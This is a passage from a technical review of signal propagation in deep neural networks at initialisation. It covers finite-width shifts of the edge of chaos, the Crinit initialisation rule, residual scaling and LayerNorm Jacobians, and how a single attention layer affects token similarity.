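For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, a₁ is −1.68 and the shift is about 7.9/N. The coefficient 7.9 is much larger than 1.68 because raising σ_w² also raises q*, which pushes neurons into the flat parts of tanh and cancels most of the gain in χ₁. At width 64 the formula gives a shift of 0.12 in the edge, from σ_w² = 1.76 to 1.88. The simulated shift was 0.14, and the discrepancy shrank with width, as expected if the formula is missing a higher-order term. At width 1,000 the shift is about 0.008.

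Without biases, the edge moves much further, by an amount of order 1/√N. It is at σ_w² = 1.31 for width 64 and 1.13 for width 256, compared with 1 at infinite width.

Most pairs of inputs to a network follow the drift. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks, which had 200 layers of 64 neurons and were initialized at the infinite-width edge of chaos. The distance shrank for 93% of all pairs. About 40% of the variance in ln D was common to all pairs in a network, and the rest differed from pair to pair.

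### Gradients at finite width

Backpropagated gradients follow the same random walk. The Jacobian and its transpose have the same singular values, so they stretch random vectors by factors with the same distribution. The agreement is exact at any width when the error vector at the output points in a random direction. Earlier mean-field calculations showed only that the averages agree.

Caesar measured the squared gradient 96 layers below the output in tanh networks of width 64 with σ_b² = 0.05. On the infinite-width edge, its median was 0.08 times the value at the output, while its mean was 1.6 times that value. On the finite-width edge, the median was 0.83. The gradient of a real loss on MNIST images gave nearly the same medians, 0.08 and 0.81.

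Bukva and colleagues found that tanh networks of width 784 trained well up to about 270 layers. By the same formula, the drift at that depth reduces the typical squared gradient only to about 56%, so it is probably not the main reason why deeper networks did worse.

### Why calculations and simulations disagreed

Before Caesar's paper, the effect of finite width on the edge of chaos was in dispute. Grosvenor and Jefferson, and separately Terin, calculated no shift at order 1/N, although they warned that their expansions might miss one. In several simulations, the transition occurred at a larger weight variance than in the infinite-width limit, and the difference shrank as width increased.

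Caesar attributes the disagreement to the difference between mean and typical values. The calculations averaged over networks, whereas the simulations followed individual ones. If ln D is Gaussian, the mean of D grows at (a₁ + b₁/2)/N on the infinite-width edge. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, b₁ is 3.99, so the mean grows at 0.32/N while the typical distance shrinks at 1.68/N. The weight variance that preserves the mean therefore lies slightly below the infinite-width edge, and the one that preserves the typical distance lies above it.

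The calculations did not reveal the small downward shift of the mean because they expand in 1/N. A displaced critical point multiplies the result by e^(kℓ/N) for some constant k. At fixed depth ℓ, this factor is about 1 + kℓ/N, so the displacement appears as an ordinary 1/N correction. It can be recognized as a displacement only when the depth is comparable to the width N.

The upward shift of the typical distance is well established, since theory and exact simulation agree closely. The estimate for the mean is rougher because rare networks dominate the mean. For widths of 64 and above, the mean's measured growth rate along the edge was between +0.1/N and +0.8/N, but the Gaussian estimate was up to 50% too high at small q*.

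### The test with orthogonal weights

If random stretching causes the shift, weights that stretch vectors less randomly should reduce it. An orthogonal matrix scaled by σ_w multiplies every vector's length by exactly σ_w, so only the activation function makes the distance fluctuate. The infinite-width edge does not move. Caesar's theory predicts a₁ = −0.51 for orthogonal tanh networks at σ_b² = 0.05, about a third of the Gaussian value.

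The measured shift was about a quarter of the Gaussian one, which supports the proposed mechanism. However, the measured drift and shift were 13 to 18% smaller than the orthogonal theory predicts, and Caesar could not find the cause. The gap in the shift appeared at widths from 64 to 256. A neglected higher-order term should have shrunk about fourfold over that range, so the theory probably lacks a term of order 1/N. This term may arise because single neurons are not exactly Gaussian when the weights are orthogonal.

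*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) provides independent support from tanh-like networks at the end point of the edge, where σ_b² = 0. With Gaussian weights, random fluctuations of order L/N blurred the relation between input and output similarity, which became clear only after averaging over several networks. Orthogonal weights removed the leading fluctuations. This fits Caesar's formula, in which a₁ for orthogonal weights vanishes as q* goes to zero.

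Orthogonal weights have a large effect on training. With σ_w² = 1 and no biases, they raised the mean MNIST accuracy of Caesar's 96-layer tanh networks of width 64 from 71% to 94.3%.

### The one-nat limit on compression

The finite-width edge is a curve, so an initialisation rule must also specify q*. Caesar measured compression as how much the range of ln(1 − c) across pairs of inputs shrinks from input to output. A compression of one nat means the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of 1 − c shrinks by a factor of e.

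Caesar's limit of κL ≈ 2, beyond which output similarities lose information about input similarities, corresponds to a compression of about one nat. Below this limit, the information depended only on N/L and was close to

½ log₂(1 + 1.2 N/L) bits per pair

The formula gives 1.85 bits when the network is ten times as wide as it is deep, and 0.57 bits when width and depth are equal. It has this form because the random walk adds noise with a variance of order L/N to ln(1 − c). Tanh networks transmitted 1.3 to 4.6 times as much information as ReLU networks.

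The limit of one nat is empirical, and the information measure is only a proxy because it treats the scatter between pairs as Gaussian noise. In training runs, accuracy was best at a compression of between 0.5 and 1 nat, which roughly supports the limit.

### Crinit

Caesar combined these results in an initialisation rule called Crinit, for critical initialisation. For tanh and similar functions it has four steps.

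1. Choose the q* at which the compression over L layers is one nat.
2. Set σ_w² = e^(−a₁/N)/E[φ′²], which places the network on the finite-width edge.
3. Set σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ²], so that q* is the fixed point. If this is negative, use the point of the finite-width edge with zero bias.
4. Choose the first layer's weights so that the signal starts at q*.

For 32 layers of 64 neurons, this gives σ_w² = 1.498 and σ_b² = 0.0065, compared with 1.466 and 0.013 without the finite-width correction. For 96 layers of the same width, the bias variance would be negative, so Crinit uses σ_w² = 1.31 and no biases. For leaky ReLU, Crinit instead sets the slope α according to depth, from 0.59 at 32 layers to 0.74 at 96.

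The table shows mean test accuracy on MNIST after two epochs for networks of width 64, without normalisation or residual connections. Caesar trained 100 networks for each entry, at the best of three learning rates.

| Initialisation | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1, no biases | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, infinite-width edge at the recommended q* | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| tanh, Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |
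| tanh, orthogonal weights, Crinit | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| ReLU, σ_w² = 2 | 91.0% | 49.1% |
| leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The last entry leaves out 21 networks that diverged. At a third of the learning rate none diverged, and the mean was 91.1%.

The finite-width correction itself contributes little to these gains. At 96 layers, Crinit is 0.9 percentage points ahead of the infinite-width edge (standard error 1.2). At 32 layers, Caesar compared the two in 1,000 paired runs and found the same accuracy, although Crinit needed 4% fewer steps to reach 85% training accuracy. At width 32, where the correction is twice as large, it needed 11% fewer steps.

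The choice of q* and the initialization of the first layer matter more. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Caesar also tuned the weight variance of the standard rules. Crinit was more accurate than the best tuned rule in eight of twelve comparisons and statistically tied in the other four. With a standard first layer, it was more accurate in only two, tied in nine and less accurate in one. Crinit's first-layer weights are smaller, so each step of gradient descent changes them by a larger fraction. A separate test indicated that this faster learning accounts for the first layer's benefit, and therefore for much of Crinit's lead over the tuned rules.

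The search did support the theory's finite-width correction to the weight variance. Among tanh networks without biases, the best variances were 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the predicted finite-width value of 1.31 and well above the infinite-width value of 1.

Crinit for tanh also performs poorly when the network is much deeper than it is wide. With 96 layers of 32 Gaussian neurons, it reached only 66% accuracy on MNIST, and the infinite-width edge reached 68%. At this size, the finite-width edge without biases compresses similarities by 1.9 nats, almost twice the limit, while on the infinite-width edge the typical squared gradient shrinks by a factor of about 37 over the 96 layers. No choice of σ_w² and σ_b² avoids both the excess compression and the shrinking gradient. With leaky ReLU, which has no fixed signal size to maintain, Crinit reached 89% in the 78 of 100 networks that did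 not diverge.

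## Residual connections and the derivative of LayerNorm

A plain network with 100 layers needs carefully chosen variances, and if it is also narrow, no choice works well. In practice, most deep networks avoid this problem with residual connections, often combined with LayerNorm. Both change the recursions for q, p and the gradient.

### The maps with a residual connection

A residual layer computes

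z(ℓ+1) = z(ℓ) + W(ℓ+1) φ(z(ℓ)) + b(ℓ+1)

The terms added to z(ℓ) form the residual branch, and the running sum z(ℓ) is the residual stream. According to *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022), residual networks (ResNets) were the first models successfully trained with several thousand layers.

The new weights and biases have mean zero and do not depend on z(ℓ), so the cross terms between the stream and the branch average to zero. The maps gain one term each:

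q(ℓ+1) = q(ℓ) + σ_w² E[φ(z)²] + σ_b²

p(ℓ+1) = p(ℓ) + σ_w² E[φ(z)φ(z′)] + σ_b²

where z and z′ are Gaussian with variance q(ℓ) and covariance p(ℓ). The derivative of the layer is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the branch. Their cross terms vanish too, which gives

χ(ℓ) = 1 + σ_w² E[φ′(z)²]

The variance can therefore never shrink, and χ can never fall below 1. The ordered phase disappears, and on average gradients cannot vanish on the way back to the input. They can still explode. How fast the APJN grows depends on how quickly χ − 1 falls with depth. Suppose χ(ℓ) − 1 is about C/ℓ^a. The logarithm of the APJN is then roughly the sum of these terms over the layers:

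- for a = 0 the APJN grows exponentially;
- for a between 0 and 1 it grows as e^(C′ℓ^(1−a)), a stretched exponential, with C′ = C/(1−a);
- for a = 1 it grows as the power ℓ^C;
- for a above 1 it stays bounded.

ReLU gives exponential growth because its χ is 1 + σ_w²/2 at every signal size. Without biases, the variance grows by the same factor. In *Mean Field Residual Networks*, Yang and Schoenholz (2017) studied a version with two weight matrices per layer, one before φ with variance σ_w² and one after it with variance σ_v², where the growth factor is 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2. With σ_w² = 1.69 and σ_v² = 1.5, the factor is 2.27, and their simulated ReLU networks overflowed after about 100 layers. By then the variance is about 10³⁵, close to the largest number in single-precision arithmetic.

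The weight gradients do not explode, because going back one layer multiplies the squared error by χ and divides the squared activation by χ. Their product, the squared weight gradient, stays the same. Yang and Schoenholz proved that the squared weight gradients in ReLU ResNets do not depend on the layer, apart from a bounded factor. The bias gradients do explode, because they do not include the activation.

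Residual connections also slow the compression of similarities. In a ReLU network without biases, one residual layer moves c only a fraction (σ_w²/2)/(1 + σ_w²/2) as far as a plain layer would. For σ_w² = 1 this fraction is one third, so the 1/depth² law still holds, but the same compression takes three times as many layers.

### Why tanh networks hover near the edge

Tanh never exceeds 1 in size, so a branch can add at most σ_w² + σ_b² to the variance. As q grows, nearly all neurons saturate, tanh² approaches 1, and q grows in proportion to depth:

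q(ℓ) ≈ (σ_w² + σ_b²) ℓ

The derivative φ′ is close to zero except for pre-activations near zero. A Gaussian with variance q has density 1/√(2πq) there, and the integral of φ′² over all z is 4/3 for tanh. Hence

E[φ′(z)²] ≈ (4/3)/√(2πq) ≈ 0.53/√q

With q proportional to ℓ, χ − 1 falls as 1/√ℓ, which is the stretched-exponential case with a = 1/2. Without biases, summing over the layers gives

APJN ≈ e^(1.06 σ_w √ℓ)

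up to a factor that varies as a power of ℓ. Quadrupling the depth only doubles the exponent. Yang and Schoenholz proved this law, with the constant (4/3)√(2/π) ≈ 1.06, for residual networks with tanh. In their simulations, the formula became very accurate from about 1,000 layers on.

Doshi and colleagues derived the corresponding law for erf and named the regime subcritical. In this regime, χ ≈ 1 + C/√ℓ with C = 2σ_w²/(π√(σ_w² + σ_b²)). They write the APJN as e^(√(ℓ/λ)), where λ = 1/(4C²) replaces the ordinary depth scale. Without biases, λ is about 0.6 layers for σ_w² = 1 and about 60 layers for σ_w² = 0.01.

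The similarity of two inputs also converges slowly. When most neurons are saturated, tanh(z) is nearly the sign of z, and the average product of the signs of two Gaussians with similarity c is (2/π) arcsin(c). Each new layer therefore contributes a pair of signals with similarity

[σ_w² (2/π) arcsin(c) + σ_b²] / (σ_w² + σ_b²)

The stream at layer ℓ contains about ℓ earlier contributions, so a new one closes only about 1/ℓ of the gap between c and this value. The distance to the fixed point c* then decays as a power of depth, whereas in a plain tanh network off the edge of chaos it decays exponentially. Without biases, c* is 0 and the distance falls as ℓ^(−0.36), so depth must grow nearly sevenfold to halve it. Large biases raise c* toward 1 and the decay exponent toward 1/2.

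Yang and Schoenholz describe such networks as hovering over the edge of chaos. The fixed point is chaotic, since c* is below 1, but at the depths used in practice, most pairs of inputs are still far from it. Their recursions for size and similarity closely matched simulated tanh networks with 200 layers of 1,000 neurons.

### Which variances trained best

Yang and Schoenholz trained grids of residual networks on MNIST, varying σ_w² and the depth L. Since the growth of the squared gradient in a tanh network depends on σ_w√L, the theory predicts that deeper networks need smaller weights. The largest σ_w² that gave the best test accuracy did follow a curve of the form σ_w²L = constant, with a constant of 170 for networks with one weight matrix per layer and 145 for those with two. With one matrix, the largest σ_w² is about 1.7 for a 100-layer network and 0.57 for a 300-layer network. By the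 leading term of the formula, the squared gradient grows by a factor of about a million along this curve, so tanh ResNets reached their best test accuracy even with considerable gradient explosion.

The best σ_w² is above zero, so gradient explosion cannot be the only factor that affects accuracy. Yang and Schoenholz suggest that at small σ_w² the network's limited ability to separate inputs becomes the constraint. For ReLU, by contrast, the most accurate networks were those with the largest gradient growth that still avoided overflow, and accuracy tracked the distance between two signals at the output. This fits the result that ReLU weight gradients have the same size in every layer. Similarity, which predicts trainable depth in plain networks, did not predict accuracy in any of these experiments.

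Yang and Schoenholz conclude that standard rules such as He initialisation cannot be optimal for residual networks, because the best variance depends on depth. Their argument applies to networks without normalisation, and they tested only fully connected networks on MNIST.

### Scaling the branch

The dependence on depth can be moved out of the weights and into a factor τ in front of the branch:

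z(ℓ+1) = z(ℓ) + τ [W(ℓ+1) φ(z(ℓ)) + b(ℓ+1)]

Multiplying the residual branch by τ is equivalent at initialisation to multiplying both σ_w² and σ_b² by τ². For ReLU, the growth factor over L layers becomes (1 + τ²σ_w²/2)^L. With τ = 1/√L, this tends to e^(σ_w²/2) as L grows, which is about 1.65 for σ_w² = 1.

*Stable ResNet* (2020) shows that gradients stay stable when the sum of τ² over all layers remains bounded as the depth L increases. Equal factors of 1/√L satisfy this condition, and so does τ = 1/ℓ at layer ℓ, whose squares add up to less than π²/6 ≈ 1.64. With τ = 1/√ℓ, the sum grows as ln L and the gradient grows as a power of L.

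The 1/√L factor also reduces the random fluctuations of finite networks. In a plain ReLU network at its critical point, the logarithm of the signal's squared size has variance 5L/N. In a residual ReLU network with τ = 1/√L, each layer contributes only about 2σ_w²/(LN), so the total is about 2σ_w²/N, which does not grow with depth. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) proves that, with this scaling, the limit is the same whether the width or the depth goes to infinity first. Hanin and Nica showed that the order does change the limit in plain networks.

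Stability alone does not determine τ, since smaller factors are also stable. With τ = 1/L, an untrained deep network is almost the identity function. A larger τ makes two inputs easier to tell apart but pushes the activation function into saturation, and *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets* (2023) looks for the value that best balances these effects. This value depends strongly on depth and only weakly on everything else, which explains why 1/√L works across many networks. However, the paper also cites a finding that networks with a trainable factor initialized at zero learn a factor of about 1/L, and an argument that the factor in convolutional ResNets should not depend on depth.

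### The LayerNorm Jacobian

LayerNorm takes the vector z of one layer, subtracts the mean m of its N entries and divides by their standard deviation s:

uᵢ = (zᵢ − m)/s

In practice, LayerNorm also adds a tiny constant ε to s² to avoid division by zero, then applies a trainable scale and shift to each entry, initialized to 1 and 0. The output u has mean 0 and mean square 1 whatever the size of the input z. This keeps the forward signal from exploding, but the backward pass depends on the derivative of u with respect to z, which does not have a fixed size.

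Changing one entry z_k changes u in three ways. It changes the entry itself, the mean, and the standard deviation. The derivative of m with respect to z_k is 1/N, and that of s is

∂s/∂z_k = (z_k − m)/(N s) = u_k/N

The quotient rule then gives

∂uⱼ/∂z_k = (1/s)(δⱼₖ − 1/N − uⱼu_k/N)

where δⱼₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. In matrix form, with I the identity matrix and **1** the vector of ones, the Jacobian is

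(1/s)(I − **11**ᵀ/N − uuᵀ/N)

Each of the two subtracted matrices removes one direction from the input perturbation. A perturbation along **1** adds the same number to every entry, which LayerNorm cancels by subtracting the mean. A perturbation along u scales all deviations from the mean by a common factor, which LayerNorm cancels by dividing by s. The two directions are perpendicular because the entries of u sum to zero. In the remaining N − 2 directions, the Jacobian multiplies every perturbation by 1/s.

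LayerNorm therefore has N − 2 singular values equal to 1/s and two equal to zero. Its mean squared singular value, which is the factor it contributes to the APJN, is

(1/s²)(1 − 2/N)

In a wide layer, removing two of the N directions has little effect on the squared gradient, but the factor 1/s² can change it greatly. If the entries of z have a standard deviation of 10, LayerNorm shrinks the forward signal by a factor of 10 and the squared gradient by a factor of 100.

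At large width m tends to 0 and s² tends to q, so the factor tends to 1/q. Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023), in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, carried out this calculation with the constant ε included. They obtained 1/(q + ε) with a correction of order 1/N. If the entries of z are exactly Gaussian and ε is zero, the average over initialisations can be worked out in full. It is

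(1/q)(N − 2)/(N − 3)

which exceeds 1/q by about 1% at width 100 and 0.1% at width 1,000. Individual networks vary more than this, because s² itself fluctuates by a relative amount of √(2/N), or 4.5% at width 1,000.

### Before or after the activation function

In a network without residual connections, LayerNorm can act on the pre-activations, giving φ(LayerNorm(z)), or on the activations, giving LayerNorm(φ(z)). Doshi and colleagues calculated the growth factors for both cases, and they differ considerably.

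Suppose first that LayerNorm acts on the pre-activations. The input to φ is then a standard Gaussian variable ζ in every layer, whatever the initialisation. Two constants describe the layer:

A = σ_w² E[φ′(ζ)²] and B = σ_w² E[φ(ζ)²] + σ_b²

The variance equals B after every layer. The branch derivative multiplies the squared gradient by A and LayerNorm multiplies it by 1/B, so χ = A/B. For ReLU this is σ_w²/(σ_w² + 2σ_b²), which equals 1 for every weight variance if there are no biases. For erf the critical line is σ_b ≈ 0.324 σ_w. Increasing the weight variance has little effect on χ because A and B both contain σ_w².

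When LayerNorm acts on the activations, q is σ_w² + σ_b², and

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²] / Var[φ(z)]

Here Var is the variance of the activations after subtracting their mean, and the size of the signal entering φ depends on the initialisation. The table compares the two arrangements without biases.

| LayerNorm acts on | χ for ReLU, any σ_w² | χ for erf, σ_w² = 1 | χ for erf, σ_w² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
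| pre-activations | 1 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| activations | 1.47 | 1.23 | 6.8 |

The value for ReLU is π/(π − 1), or about 1.47. ReLU activations are never negative, so part of their mean square is a common offset. LayerNorm removes the offset and scales up what is left to restore unit variance, which also enlarges perturbations. Over 50 layers, a factor of 1.47 compounds to about 200 million. When LayerNorm comes after erf, a large σ_w² saturates most neurons, but the few with inputs near zero pass on perturbations multiplied by large weights. Placing LayerNorm before erf prevents this, because the input to erf then always has variance 1.

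### Critical at every initialisation

Now put LayerNorm at the input of each residual branch, the pre-norm arrangement:

z(ℓ+1) = μ z(ℓ) + W(ℓ+1) φ(LayerNorm(z(ℓ))) + b(ℓ+1)

Doshi and colleagues include the factor μ, the strength of the residual connection, to interpolate between a plain network (μ = 0) and the usual residual network (μ = 1). The recursions are

q(ℓ+1) = μ² q(ℓ) + B and χ(ℓ) = μ² + A/q(ℓ)

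For μ below 1, q converges to B/(1 − μ²), so χ tends to μ² + (1 − μ²)A/B. This is a weighted average of 1 and A/B, the value for the network without residual connections. Residual connections therefore leave the critical line unchanged and bring all other points closer to criticality. For ReLU with σ_w² = σ_b² = 1, A/B is one third, and the depth scale is 0.9 layers at μ = 0, 7.4 layers at μ = 0.9 and 75 layers at μ = 0.99.

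At μ = 1 the variance has no fixed point. Every layer adds the same amount B, so

q(ℓ) = q(0) + Bℓ and χ(ℓ) = 1 + A/(q(0) + Bℓ)

When a = 1, the branch adds the same amount of signal at every layer, but its contribution to the gradient shrinks as 1/ℓ because LayerNorm divides by an ever larger standard deviation. For all values of σ_w² and σ_b², the APJN grows as the power ℓ^(A/B) rather than exponentially. Doshi and colleagues proved this for any activation function with a bounded slope, in the limit of infinite width. Such a network is called everywhere-critical because it is critical for every initialisation.

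The exponent depends on the activation function and the ratio of the two variances. Without biases, it is 1 for ReLU, 1.07 for GELU and 1.23 for erf. Biases lower it because they add to q without adding to the derivative. Doshi and colleagues measured the APJN of erf and GELU networks with 250 layers of 1,000 neurons, and the slopes agreed closely with the theory.

The theorem determines the growth law but not its constant. In Doshi and colleagues' networks, the first layer uses the same weight and bias variances as the others, so multiplying σ_w² and σ_b² by a common factor multiplies every q by that factor and leaves every χ unchanged. If the starting variance is instead fixed at 1, the scale of the weights matters. A 50-layer ReLU network without biases has an APJN of 1.25 at σ_w² = 0.01 and about 2,500 at σ_w² = 100. Both networks are critical, but the second is much harder to train with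 a single learning rate.

### A 50-layer example

With ReLU, σ_w² = 1, no biases and a starting variance of 1, a plain network has χ = 1/2, so 50 layers reduce the squared gradient by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Adding residual connections raises χ to 1.5, so 50 layers increase the squared gradient by a factor of about 6 × 10⁸.

With LayerNorm at the input of each branch, each layer adds 1/2 to the variance, so q(ℓ) = 1 + ℓ/2. The growth factor is

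χ(ℓ) = 1 + (1/2)/q(ℓ) = q(ℓ+1)/q(ℓ)

In the product over all layers, every variance except the first and last cancels, and the APJN is q(50)/q(0) = 26.

The table adds erf networks with the same settings, computed by iterating the recursions.

| Residual network, 50 layers | Final variance q | APJN |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no LayerNorm | 6 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁸ |
| erf, no LayerNorm | 42 | 3,800 |
| ReLU, LayerNorm | 26 | 26 |
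| erf, LayerNorm | 24 | 47 |

The erf network without LayerNorm has nearly the same forward signal as the networks with it, since its variance also grows in proportion to depth. *Normalization-free transformers are subcritical* explains this geometrically. An S-shaped function saturates once the pre-activations are large, and so acts as a normalisation. But the gradient of the erf network without LayerNorm grows about 80 times as much as that of the erf network with it, because saturation and LayerNorm treat perturbations differently. LayerNorm passes on nearly every perturbation but multiplies its squared size by 1/q. In a saturated layer, only a fraction of about 1/√q of the neurons responds, but at full strength. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, traces the difference between power-law and stretched-exponential growth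 in transformers to these two rates.

With ReLU, LayerNorm automatically scales the residual branch. Since ReLU(z/√q) = ReLU(z)/√q, a pre-norm layer without biases is a residual layer with branch scale τ = 1/√q(ℓ). In the example, τ² is about 2/ℓ at large depth, which is the schedule that gives power-law growth.

LayerNorm also preserves differences between inputs. Two perpendicular inputs reach a similarity of about 0.99 after 50 layers of a plain ReLU network and 0.92 in the residual network with σ_w² = 1. With LayerNorm they reach about 0.55, because each new branch makes up a smaller part of the sum.

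LayerNorm makes the weight gradients unequal. The activations have the same size in every layer, so they no longer offset the growth of the errors, and in the example the squared weight gradient is about 17 times as large in the first layer as in the last. Training can make the imbalance worse. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that early in training, branch outputs often point in nearly the same direction as the original input vector. The length of the stream then grows in proportion to the number of layers, rather than to its square root as it would with random branches. The paper argues that this growth makes deeper models harder to train.

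### Trainability maps

To test whether criticality predicts which networks train, Doshi and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 50 layers of 500 neurons on Fashion-MNIST, with and without LayerNorm and residual connections, over a grid of σ_w and σ_b. They used SGD for ten epochs, with learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 1. Without LayerNorm or with a weak residual connection, training accuracy was high near the predicted critical lines and dropped away from them. With LayerNorm on the pre-activations and residual strength μ = 1, the networks trained at every point of the grid.

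Residual connections alone did not produce this result. For unbounded activation functions such as ReLU, they enlarged the region of exploding gradients. The erf networks with μ = 1 and no LayerNorm did better, as expected because their gradients grow more slowly, but they still depended on the initialisation.

The researchers also tried the idea on image networks with more varied layers:

- *ResNet with 110 layers, LayerNorm in place of batch normalisation.* With μ = 1, the measured χ was close to 1 at every initialisation. At σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, training accuracy rose steadily as μ increased.
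- *MLP-Mixer*, which alternates between mixing image patches and mixing channels. With 100 blocks and μ = 1, it trained well on CIFAR-10 from a range of initialisations. With μ = 0.5, it trained well only near the critical line.
- *Vision transformer with 24 layers.* The pre-norm version had χ close to 1 everywhere at μ = 1. The post-norm version was always in the ordered phase and came close to criticality only for small σ_w².

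The ResNet results also differed from the theory for μ below 1. The formula for fully connected ReLU networks without biases predicts criticality at any μ, but these ResNets were in the ordered phase. Doshi and colleagues attribute the difference to correlations between neighbouring positions in an image, which their recursions leave out. The prediction at μ = 1 still holds because it requires only that q grow in proportion to depth.

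The maps are strong evidence that an everywhere-critical network can start learning from almost any initialisation, but they show only training accuracy after a short run, not accuracy on new data.

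## What one attention layer does to the similarity of tokens

An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the whole sequence. Averages of the same set of vectors tend to be similar, so attention can make tokens alike much faster than a fully connected layer makes inputs alike. The speed depends on the size of the random numbers that determine the weights in the average.

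### Queries, keys, values and heads

Take a sequence of T tokens, where token t has a vector x_t with N entries. The variance q and the overlap p keep their definitions, with p now comparing two tokens of the same sequence. The layer multiplies each token vector by three random matrices, which gives a query W_Q x_t, a key W_K x_t and a value W_V x_t. The score of token s for token t is the scaled dot product of a query and a key:

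a_ts = (1/√N) (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_s)

The softmax function turns the T scores of token t into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

A_ts = e^(a_ts) / Σ_r e^(a_tr)

y_t = Σ_s A_ts W_V x_s

Adding the same number to all scores of a row leaves the weights unchanged, because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator.

A real attention layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own smaller matrices, so the head's width replaces N in the scores. A final random matrix W_O combines the heads' outputs. The original transformer had 8 heads of width 64, and GPT-3 had 96 heads of width 128.

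### The random scores in one row

Let the matrix entries be independent with mean zero and variances σ_Q²/N, σ_K²/N and σ_v²/N. At large width the scores are Gaussian, and averaging over W_Q and W_K gives

E[a_ts a_t′s′] = σ_a² q_tt′ q_ss′, with σ_a = σ_Q σ_K

Here q_tt′ equals q if t and t′ are the same token and p if they differ. The scores in one row share the query, so each has variance σ_a²q², and any two have covariance σ_a²qp. A row with this structure is one shared random number plus T independent Gaussians of variance

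v = σ_a² q(q − p)

The shared number doesn't affect the softmax weights, so v alone determines how uneven they are. When the tokens are alike, q − p is small, so the scores in a row are nearly equal, and so are the weights.

The covariance formula assumes that every pair of tokens has the same overlap p. Token embeddings start as independent random vectors, so p is close to 0 at the input. Giorlandino and Goldt argue that attention keeps these overlaps equal when the sequence is very long, so q and p are enough to describe all tokens.

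### From attention weights to similarity

The overlap of two outputs follows from averaging over W_V. For tokens t and t′ it is σ_v² times the sum of A_ts A_t′s′ q_ss′ over all s and s′. Every term contains p, except that the terms with s = s′ contain q. Since each row of weights adds up to 1,

q_out = σ_v² [p + (q − p) Y]

p_out = σ_v² [p + (q − p) Y_×]

where Y is the average of Σ_s A_ts² and Y_× is the average of Σ_s A_ts A_t′s for two different tokens t and t′. Y is the participation ratio. With uniform weights it is 1/T, and with all the weight on one token it is 1, so 1/Y is the effective number of tokens that a row attends to. Physicists usually call Y the inverse participation ratio for this reason.

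The new similarity is p_out/q_out. If Y and Y_× are both much smaller than c, the outputs are almost parallel. They stay apart only if rows concentrate their weight on a few tokens, and those tokens differ from row to row.

### Why few heads give a non-Gaussian output

In a fully connected layer, the variance of a pre-activation contains an average over N neurons, which converges to a fixed number as N grows. In attention, the corresponding sum is over the T tokens, and T does not grow with the width. Given the scores, each entry of y_t is Gaussian with variance σ_v²[p + (q − p) Σ_s A_ts²], and this variance remains random at infinite width. For two perpendicular tokens, it can take any value between σ_v²q/2 and σ_v²q. All N entries of y_t share the same random variance, so they are not independent.

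Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect at width 1,000 in *Infinite attention*. The output of a single head deviated clearly from a Gaussian, but the output of 100 heads did not. They proved that the output becomes Gaussian as the number of heads goes to infinity, because the independent random variances of the heads average out. In that limit, the covariance between two output tokens is the double sum above, with the product of weights replaced by its expectation.

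Practical models have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than the theorem requires. In *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) derived the exact limit for any finite number of heads. The scores converge to Gaussian variables that are independent of the values. The output is therefore Gaussian given the scores, but averaged over the scores it has heavier tails than a Gaussian. In simulations with four tokens and two heads, the measured distribution steadily approached this limit as the width grew from 16 to 1,024. The limit also fitted when each head had width 64 and the number of heads increased from 1 to 16 along with the total width. Sakai and colleagues proved the result for one layer and describe the extension to many layers as difficult.

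Every head has the same expected contribution, so the number of heads does not affect the averages q_out and p_out, only how far an individual network's values deviate from them.

### Uniform attention

The simplest approximation sets every weight to 1/T. All outputs are then the same average, so c is 1 after one layer. According to Giorlandino and Goldt, Noci and colleagues made this assumption in their 2022 study of signal propagation in transformers.

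In the large-N limit, the attention weights are exactly uniform if W_Q and W_K are independent and the layer divides the dot products by N instead of √N. Yang proposed this scaling in 2019 to obtain a Gaussian limit with any number of heads, and *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) also relies on it, because the scores then converge to fixed numbers. With independent W_Q and W_K, the scores converge to zero for every pair, so attention only averages the tokens. Hron and colleagues point out that setting W_Q = W_K avoids this, since each token then has the highest score for itself. In a long sequence, however, this adds little to a token's weight on itself. If q = 1, p = 0 and the shared matrix has σ_Q² = 1, that weight is e/(e + 1,023), or about 0.3%, in a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

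The collapse happens because softmax weights are positive. Hron and colleagues also studied a layer that uses the raw scores, which have mean zero, as weights. In the limit of many heads, the output overlap between t and t′ is q_tt′ times the sum of all squared overlaps. This sum is the same for every pair, so the layer leaves every similarity unchanged. In finite image networks with one attention layer, the raw scores gave higher accuracy than softmax when LayerNorm followed the attention layer.

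### Separate averages for numerator and denominator

A better approximation keeps the scores random but replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. Giorlandino and Goldt attribute an approach of this kind to Cowsik and colleagues (2024). Applied to the participation ratios, it takes only the Gaussian averages of e^(2a) and e^a:

Y ≈ e^v / T and Y_× ≈ e^(cv) / T

The second formula contains cv because the independent parts of two rows have correlation c. Both formulas are accurate for small v, where the sum over tokens barely fluctuates.

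For 1,024 tokens with q = 1, p = 0 and scores of variance 1, Y is e/1,024 ≈ 0.0027, equivalent to averaging about 380 tokens equally. The output similarity is Y_×/Y = 1/e ≈ 0.37. It is well below 1 because perpendicular tokens share no direction that averaging would preserve, so the small differences between the rows of weights still matter. A slight initial similarity raises the output similarity considerably, to 0.87 for c = 0.01 and 0.99 for c = 0.1.

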